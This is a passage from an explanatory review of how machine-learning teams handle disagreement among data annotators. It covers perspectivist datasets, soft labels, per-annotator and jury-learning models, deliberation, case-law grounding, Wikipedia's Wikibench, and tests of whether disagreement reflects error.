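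The term doesn't cover slips of attention, and Plank accepts a single label for questions on which people largely agree, such as what the capital of Italy is. The complaint is about the other questions, where researchers usually merge the labels or drop the disputed items. Dropping them wastes data, and a model trained only on items with high agreement can perform worse. A toxicity classifier trained that way would have no training examples like the comment about voters, although users will keep posting such comments.

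*Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, 2023) extends the argument to medicine, where most people expect one right answer. It cites a study in which 13 radiologists read 427 images. No radiologist agreed with the majority on more than 89% of the images, so Cabitza and colleagues think the majority vote represented very few, if any, of them well.

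A mismatch between the majority vote and every individual's labels is weak evidence against a single truth. If 13 radiologists were each right about 85% of images and made their mistakes independently, their majority vote would be right about more than 99%, yet each radiologist would match it only about 85% of the time. A hospital would still be glad to have that vote. The mismatch is better evidence for contested labels such as toxicity.

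### Weak and strong perspectivism

Perspectivists set out their aims in the Perspectivist Data Manifesto, an online document for researchers. According to *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* (Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2024), they ask readers not to publish datasets that contain only merged labels. They also ask readers to promote perspectivist methods, for instance in footnotes to their papers, and to send in links to relevant papers and to public datasets with individual labels.

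Frenda and colleagues distinguish two strengths of perspectivism. Weak perspectivists collect and analyse every annotator's labels, and under the manifesto they would publish them too. Strong perspectivists also use the individual labels to train or test models. Valerio Basile made much the same distinction in a talk, APPIA's *The Perspectivist Approach to Natural Language Processing* (2022), where he described strong perspectivism as extending the manifesto's principle from the data to the whole process. For the comment about voters, a weak perspectivist could publish all ten labels and still train a classifier on "toxic", while a strong perspectivist would train it on the six-to-four split or on the ten separate labels.

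Cabitza and colleagues use "weak" more loosely, to cover teams that gather many labels and then merge them, and even experts who meet to discuss a case and settle on one answer. By that standard, Snow and colleagues were weak perspectivists in 2008 when they averaged ten cheap labels per headline, so this definition hardly separates perspectivism from what developers already did.

Cabitza and colleagues recommend letting annotators choose several labels or none, and say how confident they are. They advise teams to recruit people with different backgrounds and skills, and to use at least 12 annotators for a yes-or-no question if they want a majority to be statistically significant. They also want developers to ask "whose opinion is the model relying on in its prediction?"

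### Publishing labels annotator by annotator

Prabhakaran, Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, describe four amounts of information that a team can publish. For the comment about voters, they would look like this:

1. The merged label, "toxic".
2. The split, 60% toxic and 40% not toxic.
3. Each person's label under an anonymous number, so that annotator 1 said "toxic", annotator 2 said "not toxic" and so on.
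4. The same labels with information about each annotator, such as age, politics or relevant experience.

Only the last two show whether the same four people object every time. Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend publishing individual labels and letting users of the dataset decide whether and how to merge them. They also recommend including annotators' background information where a team can do so responsibly.

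To find out whose views a majority vote captures, they measured each annotator's agreement with the vote on eight tasks from three datasets. For disgust in online comments, kappa was below 0.3 for 27 of the 82 annotators. For sentiment, agreement was very low for more than 450 of the 1,481 annotators. On the sentiment task, White annotators agreed with the vote slightly more than Black annotators did (average kappa 0.42 and 0.37), but agreement did not differ significantly between men and women or between political groups.

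Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that some of the annotators with low agreement may have been careless or have misunderstood the task. The emotion labels were also rare, which tends to lower kappa. But researchers can investigate these explanations only with the individual labels, which is a good reason to publish those labels whatever the explanation is.

### Soft labels

The simplest way to use disagreement in training is to replace "toxic" with a soft label of 60% toxic. During training, a computer adjusts the model to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far the predictions are from the labels. The usual loss is cross-entropy:

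loss = −[p × ln(q) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)]

Here p is the share of annotators who said "toxic" and q is the probability that the model gives to "toxic". With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A majority label sets p to 1, while the soft label sets it to 0.6:

| Model's prediction | Loss with the majority label | Loss with the soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 60% toxic | 0.51 nats | 0.67 nats |
| 95% toxic | 0.05 nats | 1.23 nats |

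If 60% of annotators choose a label, a model trained on the majority label lowers its loss by becoming more certain, while a model trained on the soft label has the lowest loss when it predicts exactly 60%, and its loss rises if it is overconfident. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that merged labels force models to express false confidence about ambiguous items, which is odd because neural networks already output probabilities.

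Developers can get a similar effect with ordinary labels. Cabitza and colleagues suggest copying each item once for every label it received, so the comment about voters would appear six times labelled "toxic" and four times labelled "not toxic". *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) tests a method that draws a new label at random on each pass through the data, so this comment would be "toxic" in about six passes out of ten. Individual training steps differ from those with soft labels, but on average training minimises the same loss.

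A soft label shows what share of people disagree but not who they are, and even that share is only an estimate. If 60% of all possible annotators would call a comment toxic, a random sample of ten would produce between four and eight "toxic" labels about 90% of the time. Many datasets have only three labels per item, so their soft labels are much cruder.

### One output per annotator

*Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) describes a model that predicts each annotator's label separately. The data were 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators had labelled for hate speech, with about three labels per post. The language model BERT turned each post into a list of 768 numbers, and a small output layer for each annotator used them to predict that person's label. All 18 layers shared the same BERT, so each annotator's labels also helped train the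 model to process posts for the others.

The researchers compared this design with a model trained on majority votes, with 18 completely separate models, and with a simpler shared model in which one layer produced all 18 predictions. To get a single answer from the last three, they took a majority vote of the predictions. They then tested all four against the annotators' majority vote:

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Training time (minutes) |
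|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority votes | 49.5 | 68.8 | 57.3 | 20.5 |
| 18 separate models | 64.0 | 46.1 | 53.5 | 158.4 |
| Shared model, one output layer | 66.0 | 50.2 | 56.9 | 22.8 |
| Shared model, a layer per annotator | 59.0 | 60.0 | 59.5 | 22.3 |

Precision is the percentage of flagged posts that the majority considered hateful, recall is the percentage of hateful posts that the model flagged, and F1 combines the two. The model with a layer per annotator had the best F1, and it took less than two minutes longer to train than the ordinary model. Davani and colleagues suggest that each annotator is fairly consistent, whereas the majority vote depends on who labels each post. The separate models probably did worse because each learned only from the posts that one person labelled.

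The gain came from fewer false alarms. The ordinary model found more of the hate speech, so a platform that worries most about missing it might still prefer that model. The examples also include both a success and a failure for the new model. A third of the annotators labelled "Traitors deserve to be shot" as hate speech, as did seven of the 18 outputs, so the new model matched the majority while the ordinary one wrongly flagged the post. But every annotator labelled a post saying it was OK to be a Nazi as hate speech, and only eight of the 18 outputs did.

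Separate predictions also give an estimate of how much people will disagree. The researchers multiplied the share of outputs that were "hate speech" by the share that were not, which gives 0 for a unanimous prediction and 0.25 for an even split. The average was 0.049 when the model matched the majority and 0.170 when it didn't. A platform could therefore send the most divided predictions to a human moderator.

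When Davani and colleagues tried the method on six emotions in Reddit comments, with 82 annotators, it did worse than the ordinary model on anger, disgust, fear and surprise, and better on joy and sadness. The ranges of the scores largely overlapped, so there was almost no difference. Six annotators had fewer than 100 labels each, and some had no positive examples of an emotion for the model to learn from. With only the 53 annotators who had labelled more than 1,000 comments, the method did better than the ordinary model on four of the six emotions, but the ranges still overlapped.

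### Annotator embeddings

An output layer for each person becomes impractical with thousands of annotators who have each labelled a few comments. Annotator embeddings avoid this by representing each person as a short list of numbers, which the computer learns from that person's labels. One shared function then combines the numbers for the comment with the numbers for the annotator:

P(label) = softmax(φ(comment, annotator))

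Here φ is the function the model learns, and softmax converts its output into probabilities. Two people who usually give the same labels can be represented by similar numbers, so the model can use one person's labels to help predict the other's. Xu and Jurgens describe this as the main advantage over separate output layers. Some versions add age, gender or other background information, and jury learning uses such predictions to assemble a panel of simulated annotators.

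*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators who tend to agree and models each group. This did better than both majority voting and modelling every annotator separately, and it needed less computing than the latter.

These methods answer different questions:

| Method | A question it can answer | A question it cannot answer |
|---|---|---|
| Published individual labels | Who objected to this comment? | Who would object to a new one? |
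| Soft labels | What share of annotators would object to a new comment? | Which annotators would object? |
| One output per annotator | Would annotator 7 object? | Would someone outside the team object? |
| Annotator embeddings | Would someone with only a few labels object? | Would the objection be a good one? |

### Whether training on disagreement helps

In 2022 Plank wrote that training directly on individual labels had shown more promise for images than for text, and that the evidence was scarce. There is more evidence now, and most of it favours keeping the disagreement in the data, although the gains vary a lot.

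Soft labels seem to help most on ambiguous items. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) collected new human labels for two sets of images and separated the effect of new majority labels, which corrected mistakes in the old ones, from the effect of the extra information in soft labels. On the more ambiguous images, soft labels added 4.0 to 7.1 percentage points of accuracy beyond the corrections, with every type of model tested. The benefit was smaller on the handwritten digits of MNIST, where the original labels were already very reliable.

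*Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) describes a large 2025 study in which two simple methods beat the more complex ones: training on soft labels, and treating each annotator's label as a separate training example. Xu and Jurgens, who reviewed more than 110 works, found that the most successful models let annotators share some information while still allowing them to differ. These results are compatible if the best method depends on the aim. A developer who only wants to predict the overall split among annotators may not need a model of each person, while one who wants to predict individuals' labels needs some way to cope with having few labels from each person.

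The enthymeme experiments show how fragile a gain can be. An enthymeme is an argument that leaves a premise or conclusion unstated, such as a tweet that condemns a politician for requiring vaccines without saying why that was wrong. Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, had five annotators look for enthymemes in 1,482 tweets about covid and immigration, with at least three annotators per tweet. They trained one model on majority labels and another on soft labels:

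| Data | Labels used in training | Macro-F1 | Share of enthymemes found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development tweets (1,333) | Majority | 0.676 | 67.1% |
| Development tweets (1,333) | Soft | 0.694 | 64.8% |
| Test tweets (149) | Majority | 0.647 | 60.8% |
| Test tweets (149) | Soft | 0.676 | 70.6% |

Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for tweets with and without an enthymeme, rose on both the development and test sets. Pastor and Oostdijk stress that the soft-label model found a larger share of the enthymemes in the test set than the majority-label model did, which they expected because annotators disagree most about enthymemes. However, only about a third of the test tweets contained one, so the gain amounts to roughly five more tweets. On the much larger development set, the soft-label model found a slightly smaller share.

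The two models also used different loss functions, so the labels were not the only difference between them. The soft labels came from the Dawid–Skene model, so a label of 60% means an estimated 60% chance that the tweet contains an enthymeme, not that 60% of people see one. Pastor and Oostdijk call their results preliminary and say that further experiments would have to isolate the effect of disagreement.

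Plank found that most papers introducing such methods still tested them against a single gold label, a measure of success that a perspectivist might question. The 2.2-point gain in F1 on hate speech, for example, means that modelling each annotator helped to predict the majority label. This should interest a developer who wants the majority's answer, but it doesn't show that the model serves the minority any better. Comparing the model's predicted split with the annotators' split is fairer, though *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* points out that this tests how well the model matches human opinion, not whether it makes good decisions.

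### Mistakes and prejudice in the data

Defenders of the single label point out that keeping every label also keeps the careless ones. Annotators on the enthymeme project reported that the quality of their work dropped after about two hours a day, but in the data a label from the third hour looks the same as a real difference in perspective. Valette (2024), in *What Does Perspectivism Mean?*, criticises perspectivism in terms of how managers organise annotation work. Xu and Jurgens cite the article when they warn that poor working conditions can make people less consistent and so increase disagreement.

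Perspectivists can reply that the usual filter, which removes annotators for disagreeing with the rest, is worse. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) separates two meanings of "bias" that developers often confuse. An annotator is biased in the statistical sense if her labels are far from the average, and in the social sense if she is prejudiced. Someone who belongs to the group under attack may be far from the average because she understands an insult that the others missed, in which case removing her would make the labels worse.

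Fleisig and colleagues recommend checks that don't depend on the majority. A team can ask people to label some items twice, and can also include a few items on which it thinks nobody could reasonably disagree. These checks don't penalise careful annotators who disagree with the majority, such as the two who objected to the jokes about religion. It is harder to tell error from real variation across a whole dataset.

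Prejudice is a different problem, because a prejudiced annotator can be attentive and consistent. If an annotator always labels a slur against one group "not toxic", a model with an output for each annotator will learn to do the same. Fleisig and colleagues observe that perspectivists rarely say which disagreements they would accept. A painting of a bird can reasonably be labelled "painting" or "bird" but not "cat", and hate speech needs similar limits. Fleisig and colleagues want teams to set these limits before labelling starts and publish them, so that other people can object.

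This is a sensible answer, but it gives up some of perspectivism's appeal, because a team that excludes the bigot's labels is no longer simply recording what people think. The team could keep those labels in the published dataset and leave them out of training, which would at least let others see what it excluded.

### Cost, privacy and missing people

Cabitza and colleagues accept that hiring several annotators can be too slow or expensive, especially in medicine. On the enthymeme project, labelling every tweet would have taken one person about 198 hours, and the researchers had to reduce most annotators' workloads. But many teams already collect several labels per item and then discard the differences, so publishing every label would take little extra work. Plank also hypothesises that a team might manage with fewer items if each had more labels.

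Publishing information about annotators can compromise their privacy. The sentiment dataset that Prabhakaran and colleagues studied had two annotators who identified as Middle Eastern and one who identified as non-binary. An acquaintance who knew that the non-binary annotator had taken part could find all their labels, even if the dataset omitted names. A team can leave out such details or combine small groups, but then researchers lose the information they need to study those groups. Fleisig and colleagues add that asking minorities for more labels can unfairly burden them if the resulting system doesn't serve them better. They mention methods that need less data from each person, and arrangements that let a community keep control of its data.

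Keeping every label also doesn't capture the views of people who weren't hired as annotators. Fleisig and colleagues cite a 2016 survey in which US workers on Mechanical Turk were younger and more often white than the general population. *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (2025) warns that recruitment often leaves out the most relevant perspectives before anyone merges the labels. If none of the ten annotators belongs to the religion in the jokes, they may all find the jokes harmless, and neither a soft label nor an embedding would reveal a problem.

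### One comment and one decision

A platform with ten predicted labels for a comment must still either delete the comment or leave it up. Davani and colleagues reply that the platform can wait until the end to merge the predictions. It can then take a majority vote, give some people's predictions more weight or ask a moderator, and it can change the rule without collecting new labels. This is an advantage over a dataset whose labels were merged at the start.

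Disagreement matters less in some products because they can satisfy people who disagree. Fleisig and colleagues imagine one annotator who prefers a chatbot's answer because it avoids discrimination and another who prefers a rival answer because it is concise. The chatbot can write a third answer that does both. A personal filter can also give each reader different results. Fleisig and colleagues point out that someone must still decide when this is appropriate, since a system that adapts to its users could support misinformation they already believe.

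Fleisig and colleagues also argue that people's views need not always count equally. A medical task needs people with medical training, while all members of a community should have a say in its rules. On this view, developers who use a majority vote are choosing whose views count, often without noticing. The platform can see from individual labels that four in ten annotators would leave the comment about voters up, but it still has to decide whether that is enough to keep it up.

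## The view that someone must decide: rules, juries and deliberation

A platform has to delete the comment about voters or leave it up, so some researchers treat a contested label as a decision. They ask who should make that decision and by what procedure, so that people who would have decided differently still have some reason to accept it.

### A belief or a ruling

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two jobs that developers give annotators, often without saying which. In descriptive annotation, annotators report their own beliefs, while in prescriptive annotation they apply a single belief that someone has written into the guidelines.

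To show the difference, the researchers randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not:

| Group | Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
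| Control | Same as the prescriptive group | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The most informative result comes from the control group, who were asked to apply criteria but given only a short definition. They disagreed about as much as the people who gave their personal feelings, and largely about the same posts. Röttger and colleagues think most language datasets have the same problem, in that they neither survey people's beliefs properly nor apply one belief consistently.

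The high agreement in the prescriptive group shows that people can follow a detailed rule, but not that the rule is a good one.

Descriptive annotation suits a researcher who wants to know how views of hate speech differ, and prescriptive annotation suits a company that has to enforce a policy. When annotators apply a policy, disagreement suggests that one of them made a mistake or that the guidelines have a gap, so kappa is a useful check on quality. In a survey of beliefs, kappa measures at best how subjective the task is.

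Surveys and policies both take a lot of work to do well. A survey needs dozens or even hundreds of annotators per item to represent a population, and one study that recruited 641 people covered only 15 posts. A policy needs long guidelines (those a Facebook whistleblower shared in 2021 were 300 pages long), and annotators still have to use their own judgement in cases the guidelines don't cover.

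The wording of the question can also change the answer. Fleisig and colleagues describe an experiment in which some annotators judged whether an outfit matched a description, and others judged whether it broke a dress code based on the same description. Annotators were less likely to say that an outfit broke the code than to say that it had the features the code prohibited. A platform that asks annotators whether a comment insults someone, and deletes it if they say yes, may therefore delete some comments that the same annotators would not say broke its rule against insults. It would do better to ask whether the comment breaks the rule.

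### Twelve predicted votes

Someone still has to write the rule. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) have the developer choose people rather than write a rule. Their method needs a dataset that keeps individual labels and some information about each annotator. They used 107,620 social media comments, each rated from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic) by five people from a pool of 17,280. If a rating of 1 or more counts as toxic, two annotators of the same comment disagreed 35.9% of the time.

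The method has five steps:

1. **Model each annotator.** To predict how a person would rate a new comment, a neural network combines the comment's text with that person's annotator embedding and groups, such as gender, race and political affiliation.
2. **Fill twelve seats.** The developer describes who should sit in each seat, for example a Black woman or a conservative.
3. **Draw many juries.** The computer picks annotators at random to fit those descriptions, and repeats this 100 times.
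4. **Take the median verdict.** Each jury's score is the average of its members' predicted ratings, and the final score is the median across the juries. A few badly predicted jurors rarely change the median, but an error that affects most of them will.
5. **Report how often the verdict changes.** Suppose the median score for the comment about voters is 1.1, and 62 of the 100 juries score it 1 or more. The verdict is "toxic", but the developer can see that 38 juries with the same make-up would have disagreed.

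The researchers compared the predictions with those of an ordinary classifier, which gives one rating per comment. The figures are average errors in points on the five-point scale:

| Whose ratings | Ordinary classifier | Jury learning |
|---|---|---|
| All annotators in the test | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Asian annotators | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Black annotators | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| Jurors that moderators chose | 1.05 | 0.62 |
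| The average of ten annotators | 0.41 | 0.27 |

The gain on individuals isn't surprising, because a classifier that gives everyone the same answer is bound to do badly on individuals who disagree. The narrower gap between Black and Asian annotators matters more, because the ordinary classifier was much less accurate for one group than for the other. A version of the model given annotators' groups but not their identities had an error of 0.81, so most of the improvement came from learning individuals' habits.

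Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for an imaginary platform, and analysed 16 of the juries. A jury that mirrored the dataset would have been 74% White. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White jurors and 31.5 times the share of non-binary jurors, who were very rare in the dataset. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the ordinary classifier's. The comments whose verdicts changed tended to be more divisive, with pairs of annotators disagreeing on them 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the others.

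The more diverse juries probably don't account for the whole 13.6%, because the comparison also changed the model. The last row of the table shows that jury learning made better predictions even with the same annotators, so a jury that mirrored the dataset would probably have changed some verdicts too. Running the jury model with both kinds of jury would show how much the choice of jurors mattered.

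### Who fills the seats

The software can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. Suppose a joke about religion would get an average rating of 1.3 from six jurors who consider religion important and 0.6 from the other six. The jury's score is (6 × 1.3 + 6 × 0.6) / 12 = 0.95, so the joke stays up. If a seventh juror who considers religion important replaces one of the others, the score becomes (7 × 1.3 + 5 × 0.6) / 12 ≈ 1.01 and the joke comes down.

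The person who chooses the jury can therefore have as much power as the person who writes a rule. In a US court, the two sides argue about who should sit on the jury, but in jury learning the developer can choose alone. Gordon and colleagues recommend publishing the jury's make-up and letting anyone try out other juries. They also describe how a community could choose its jury together and reserve four of the seats for women when an article is about women's rights. But they warn that a platform could use a jury to avoid taking a position and to escape blame for what it deletes.

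Publishing a jury's make-up might not reveal a biased selection. *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning* (2026) compares jury consultants with machine-learning models at predicting how jurors lean. It cites decades of research in which jurors' attitudes to fairness, responsibility and authority predicted their votes. Researchers disagree about how well demographic traits predict toxicity labels. Someone who wanted a lenient jury could pick annotators who had given low ratings, and the published make-up could still look balanced.

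Even well-meaning choices about who sits on a jury depend on the categories listed on the form. Most moderators said they wanted diversity or equal representation. Their form listed seven options for race, and the average jury included 5.7 of them. With other categories, they would have chosen different juries.

It is also doubtful that a predicted juror represents anyone. A typical annotator rated only 20 comments, and the model predicts her ratings of the rest. She has no chance to ask for context, hear an argument or change her mind. The model's average error is about 0.6 points and a comment counts as toxic from a rating of 1, so the model will often get her vote wrong. Its errors partly cancel across a jury, so there is much better evidence that it can predict a group's average than that it gives any particular person a say.

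*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) uses language models as jurors with assigned profiles in criminal cases. These simulated jurors showed some tendencies that psychologists have found in human jurors, such as sticking to first impressions. But developers can't check their judgments against a real annotator's labels, as they can in jury learning, because the profiles are invented. Neither system simulates the discussion in the jury room.

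### Annotators who confer

Discussion can help developers who can't foresee every case that their guidelines need to cover. *Revolt* (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017) uses disagreement between annotators to find the unclear cases. Annotators explain their labels to each other and sort the disputed items into groups, and the developer then decides how to label each group. If one group were jokes about religion, for example, a platform that later changed its policy on them could relabel the whole group without collecting new labels.

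Discussion is slow, so it makes sense to save it for items where it might help. *Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) asks each annotator to mark a range of acceptable ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, two people who mark 0.2–0.4 and 0.6–0.8 are both fairly sure but disagree. If both mark 0.2–0.8, they agree that the comment is hard to place. The paper measures ambiguity by the average width of the ranges, and disagreement by how much less the ranges overlap than chance would predict.

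Ambiguous items get more context, such as the comment that someone was replying to. For items with high disagreement, a few people discuss their ratings online and write a guideline for future annotators. The researchers tried both methods on 50 word pairs rated for similarity and 50 comments rated for toxicity. Among the 10% of items with the most disagreement, the new guidelines reduced disagreement by 22.2% for word pairs and 11.2% for comments. Among the most ambiguous 10%, context reduced ambiguity by 21.4% for word pairs and 25.7% for comments.

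Each of these results rests on only five items. Items with extreme scores also tend to score less extremely the second time, even without a remedy. The remedies probably had some effect, because only the matching remedy produced a significant reduction. Across all the items, though, the guidelines made no significant difference to disagreement. When the researchers simulated giving each remedy only to the items that seemed to need it, both averages fell, but not significantly.

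One guideline was "Statements about policies not people are not considered toxic." It would settle some arguments, but the comment about voters attacks people for supporting a policy, so annotators could read the guideline either way.

More recent work also tries to match the remedy to the disagreement. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends correcting disagreement caused by mistakes or unclear guidelines, and recording disagreement that comes from annotators' beliefs and experiences. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025) tries to predict which arguments will divide annotators, without modelling them individually. A team could use such predictions to choose items for discussion before paying for many labels.

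### Deciding by precedent

Courts in some countries use earlier cases to interpret written laws. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023; final version 2025) applies the same idea to labels. For each new comment, a computer finds the 15 past cases with the most similar text. A person or a language model marks which of them are close enough to count as precedents, and the decisions in those cases determine the new one.

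The researchers compared this with decisions based on written rules. Three of the groups they studied were communities on the discussion site Reddit, where the choice was to keep or remove a comment. The other two were sets of people who rated toxicity from 1 to 5. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the decisions were with precedents than with rules:

| Group | People deciding | Language model deciding |
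|---|---|---|
| Had seen toxic content but not been its target | +16.7 | +23.6 |
| Had seen toxic content and been its target | +19.1 | +20.8 |
| Reddit: Coronavirus | +23.3 | +23.9 |
| Reddit: Games | +16.0 | +32.9 |
| Reddit: AmItheAsshole | +3.3 (not significant) | +10.6 (not significant) |

People also gave their own verdict after reading the past cases. In the first four groups, those free verdicts were not significantly more accurate than decisions based on rules, and the gain appeared only when the precedents were binding.

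But "accurate" here means that a decision matched the group's existing decisions or ratings, and the precedents came from the same record. A method that holds people to past decisions has an advantage on this test. The experiment is good evidence that precedents make decisions more consistent, which matters to a user whose comment is removed while a similar one stays up. It doesn't show that the decisions were better, because someone who departed from a precedent may have misread the case or may have had good reason to think the earlier moderators were wrong.

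Precedents could also preserve standards that a community has outgrown. Chen and Zhang acknowledge that norms change as new members arrive, and they see cases and written rules as complementary. For example, a community could use its disputed cases to revise its rules.

### Wikipedia's editors label their own edits

Wikipedia's volunteers use AI to find edits that damage articles. An earlier project gave each edit to one volunteer to label alone. *Wikibench* (Kuo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) introduced a system that lets editors label edits during their normal work and discuss the labels.

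Each editor gives an individual label and can mark it as low confidence. The edit also has a shared label. It starts as the first person's answer, and any editor can change it. The system doesn't set the shared label by majority vote, because Wikipedia's principle is that "polling is not a substitute for discussion". The individual labels stay on record, so someone testing a model can use the shared label and still see who disagreed with it.

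Twelve editors used the system for a week and labelled 757 edits. Early on, they disagreed about an edit that added links to a passage already full of them. Some thought it made the article harder to read, while others saw no real damage. The disagreement led them to rewrite the researchers' definition of damage so that an edit counts as not damaging if it makes an article neither better nor worse.

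To check the new shared labels, the researchers took 33 edits that the earlier project had labelled differently. Five other editors discussed these edits without seeing either set of labels, and their conclusions matched the new labels more often than the old ones. This is modest evidence, from a small group, that the labels reached through discussion reflect something more general than the views of the twelve editors who produced them.

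The labels also changed which AI model looked better. Wikipedia's developers had tested a new model on how well it predicted which edits other people would undo, and it beat the old one in almost every comparison. On the editors' labels, the old model did better, with an AUC of 0.84 against 0.79. People sometimes undo edits that are not damaging. In one case, an editor had removed vandalism and the vandal kept putting it back, so the new model correctly predicted that someone would undo the editor's change.

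Discussion on this scale can't replace the models. Wikipedia's language editions together receive about 290,000 edits a day, while the study paid its editors and asked them to join at least three discussions a day. Discussion is more practical for making test sets and improving definitions.

### Persuasion or deference

Editors in the study said that discussions usually ended in agreement. One described how he or the other person would often say "I think you have the better argument" and switch. But another worried that "small guys" would follow "big guys" because everyone could see who had given each label. A less experienced editor said it was enlightening when someone with more experience explained a different conclusion, but the final labels don't show whether an editor who switched had learned something or deferred.

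The system partly protects against conformity. Editors who labelled an edit during their normal work learned of any disagreement only after submitting their own label. Those who went to the edit's own page could see everyone else's labels first, so some of the "individual" labels may reflect other people's opinions. A team could test for conformity by collecting a private label before the discussion and another afterwards, with names hidden. If people changed their public answer but not their private one, the discussion produced compliance rather than agreement.

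When discussion fails, many teams let someone senior decide. In *SafeTutors* (2026), a test of whether AI tutors are safe for students, two annotators discussed their disagreements in the early stages, and a senior researcher decided if they couldn't agree. In the last stage, three annotators voted, and the senior researcher decided the 4.2% of cases in which all three gave different answers. This method is quick and gives a clear result, but the labels for the hardest cases reflect one person's judgement. Users of the dataset can take that into account only if the team marks those cases.

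### Correct or only acceptable

Gordon and colleagues describe jury learning as a form of procedural justice, and they don't guarantee that its results will be fair. If a developer picks racist jurors, the model will be racist. Discussion and precedent don't guarantee fairness either, since a prejudiced community can follow its own procedures carefully and still reach unfair decisions.

Whether a good procedure can make a label correct depends on the question. A fair trial can convict an innocent person, because there is a fact about what the defendant did. One of the Wikipedia edits added a picture of a coffee product. An editor in Italy saw nothing wrong with it until an editor in Singapore explained that the company logo made it a copyright violation. Discussion helped because the editor in Singapore knew the answer. If all twelve editors had approved the picture, they would all have been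 mistaken.

The dispute over extra links is different because Wikipedia's editors set the standard for their own articles. Once they agree on what counts as damage, their agreement settles whether a label is correct by that standard. Twelve volunteers can hardly speak for all of Wikipedia, but a wider discussion could decide the matter in the same way.

When a commercial platform decides what to do about the comment on voters, its decision has less authority, because the people whose comments it deletes usually had no part in writing the rule or choosing the jury. A fair procedure can't show them that they were wrong about what is toxic, but it can still give them reasons to put up with the result, especially if they can see how the platform made the decision and appeal against it.

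The platform could reflect this in its dataset by recording "removed under the rule on contempt, by seven votes to five" instead of "toxic". A model trained on such labels would learn to predict the platform's decisions, and its accuracy would measure only how well it predicted them. The Wikipedia editors limited their labels in a similar way, by attaching a statement that the data did not represent all edits and that anyone who wanted to use the labels elsewhere on Wikipedia should first get the community's agreement.

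## How much disagreement is error?

When annotators split seven to five on an item, the split is worth recording only if the five meant the labels they gave. If most minority labels are slips, developers lose little by merging the votes into a single label, and models such as Dawid and Skene's are the right tool. But if most are views that people would give again a month later, merging destroys information that a platform may need. To tell slips from views, researchers usually have to ask people to label the same item more than once.

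Researchers have three main ways to test how much disagreement is error. They can show people the same items again later, ask them to write down their reasons and review those reasons afterwards, or let people who disagree talk to each other.

### Asking the same person again

Someone who answers the same question differently a month later may have had no settled view the first time. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues recommend that researchers measure how consistently each person answers over time, as well as how much people agree with each other.

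Some studies that asked people to label the same items twice found them fairly consistent. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators compared pairs of language model responses on a five-point scale. When they saw some pairs again after a long gap, with the responses in reverse order, their ratings moved by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average. In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024), one person sorted news articles by topic twice, and the two sets of labels had a chance-corrected agreement of about 0.80. Hate speech labels may be less stable. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran note in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (2023) that these labels depend on people's emotional and moral reactions.

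This test misses errors that people repeat, and it can also make a change of mind look like an error. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled what each segment did in the story. Months later, the expert divided the texts in much the same places but gave the segments different labels. The second set of labels followed much the same sequence as the first, shifted by one step, which random slips would be unlikely to produce. This was only one reader, but the case shows that a changed label can come from a second coherent reading.

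### Reasons and second thoughts

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) let annotators judge their own mistakes. The task was natural language inference, in which people read two statements and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of statements. They could choose more than one label per pair, and they wrote a one-sentence reason for each label, giving 1,933 reasons in total.

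At least a month later, the same four people saw all the reasons, including their own, without names and marked whether each made sense for its label. The researchers counted a label as an error if none of the people who had chosen it still accepted their own reason for it.

In one pair, the first statement was that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the second was that they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators thought the first statement left open whether the second was true, because it gave no maximum. A third chose "contradiction" because 5 or 6 cents is not $5, but later rejected that reason, although two of the other three annotators accepted it. The fourth thought the second statement followed from the first, but nobody later accepted the reason given for this, not even the fourth annotator.

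Authors upheld 88.6% of their reasons. The table counts each label once per item, however many people chose it:

| Labels counted | Number | Average per item | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labels first given | 878 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Those upheld by an author | 749 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Those upheld by at least two of the other three people | 642 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

How much of the disagreement counted as error depended heavily on who judged it. The annotators began with 878 labels for 500 items, 378 more than they would have needed if each item had exactly one right label. When they reconsidered their own labels, they removed up to 129 of the extra ones, or about a third. Relying on their colleagues' judgements instead would have removed up to 236, or just over three-fifths.

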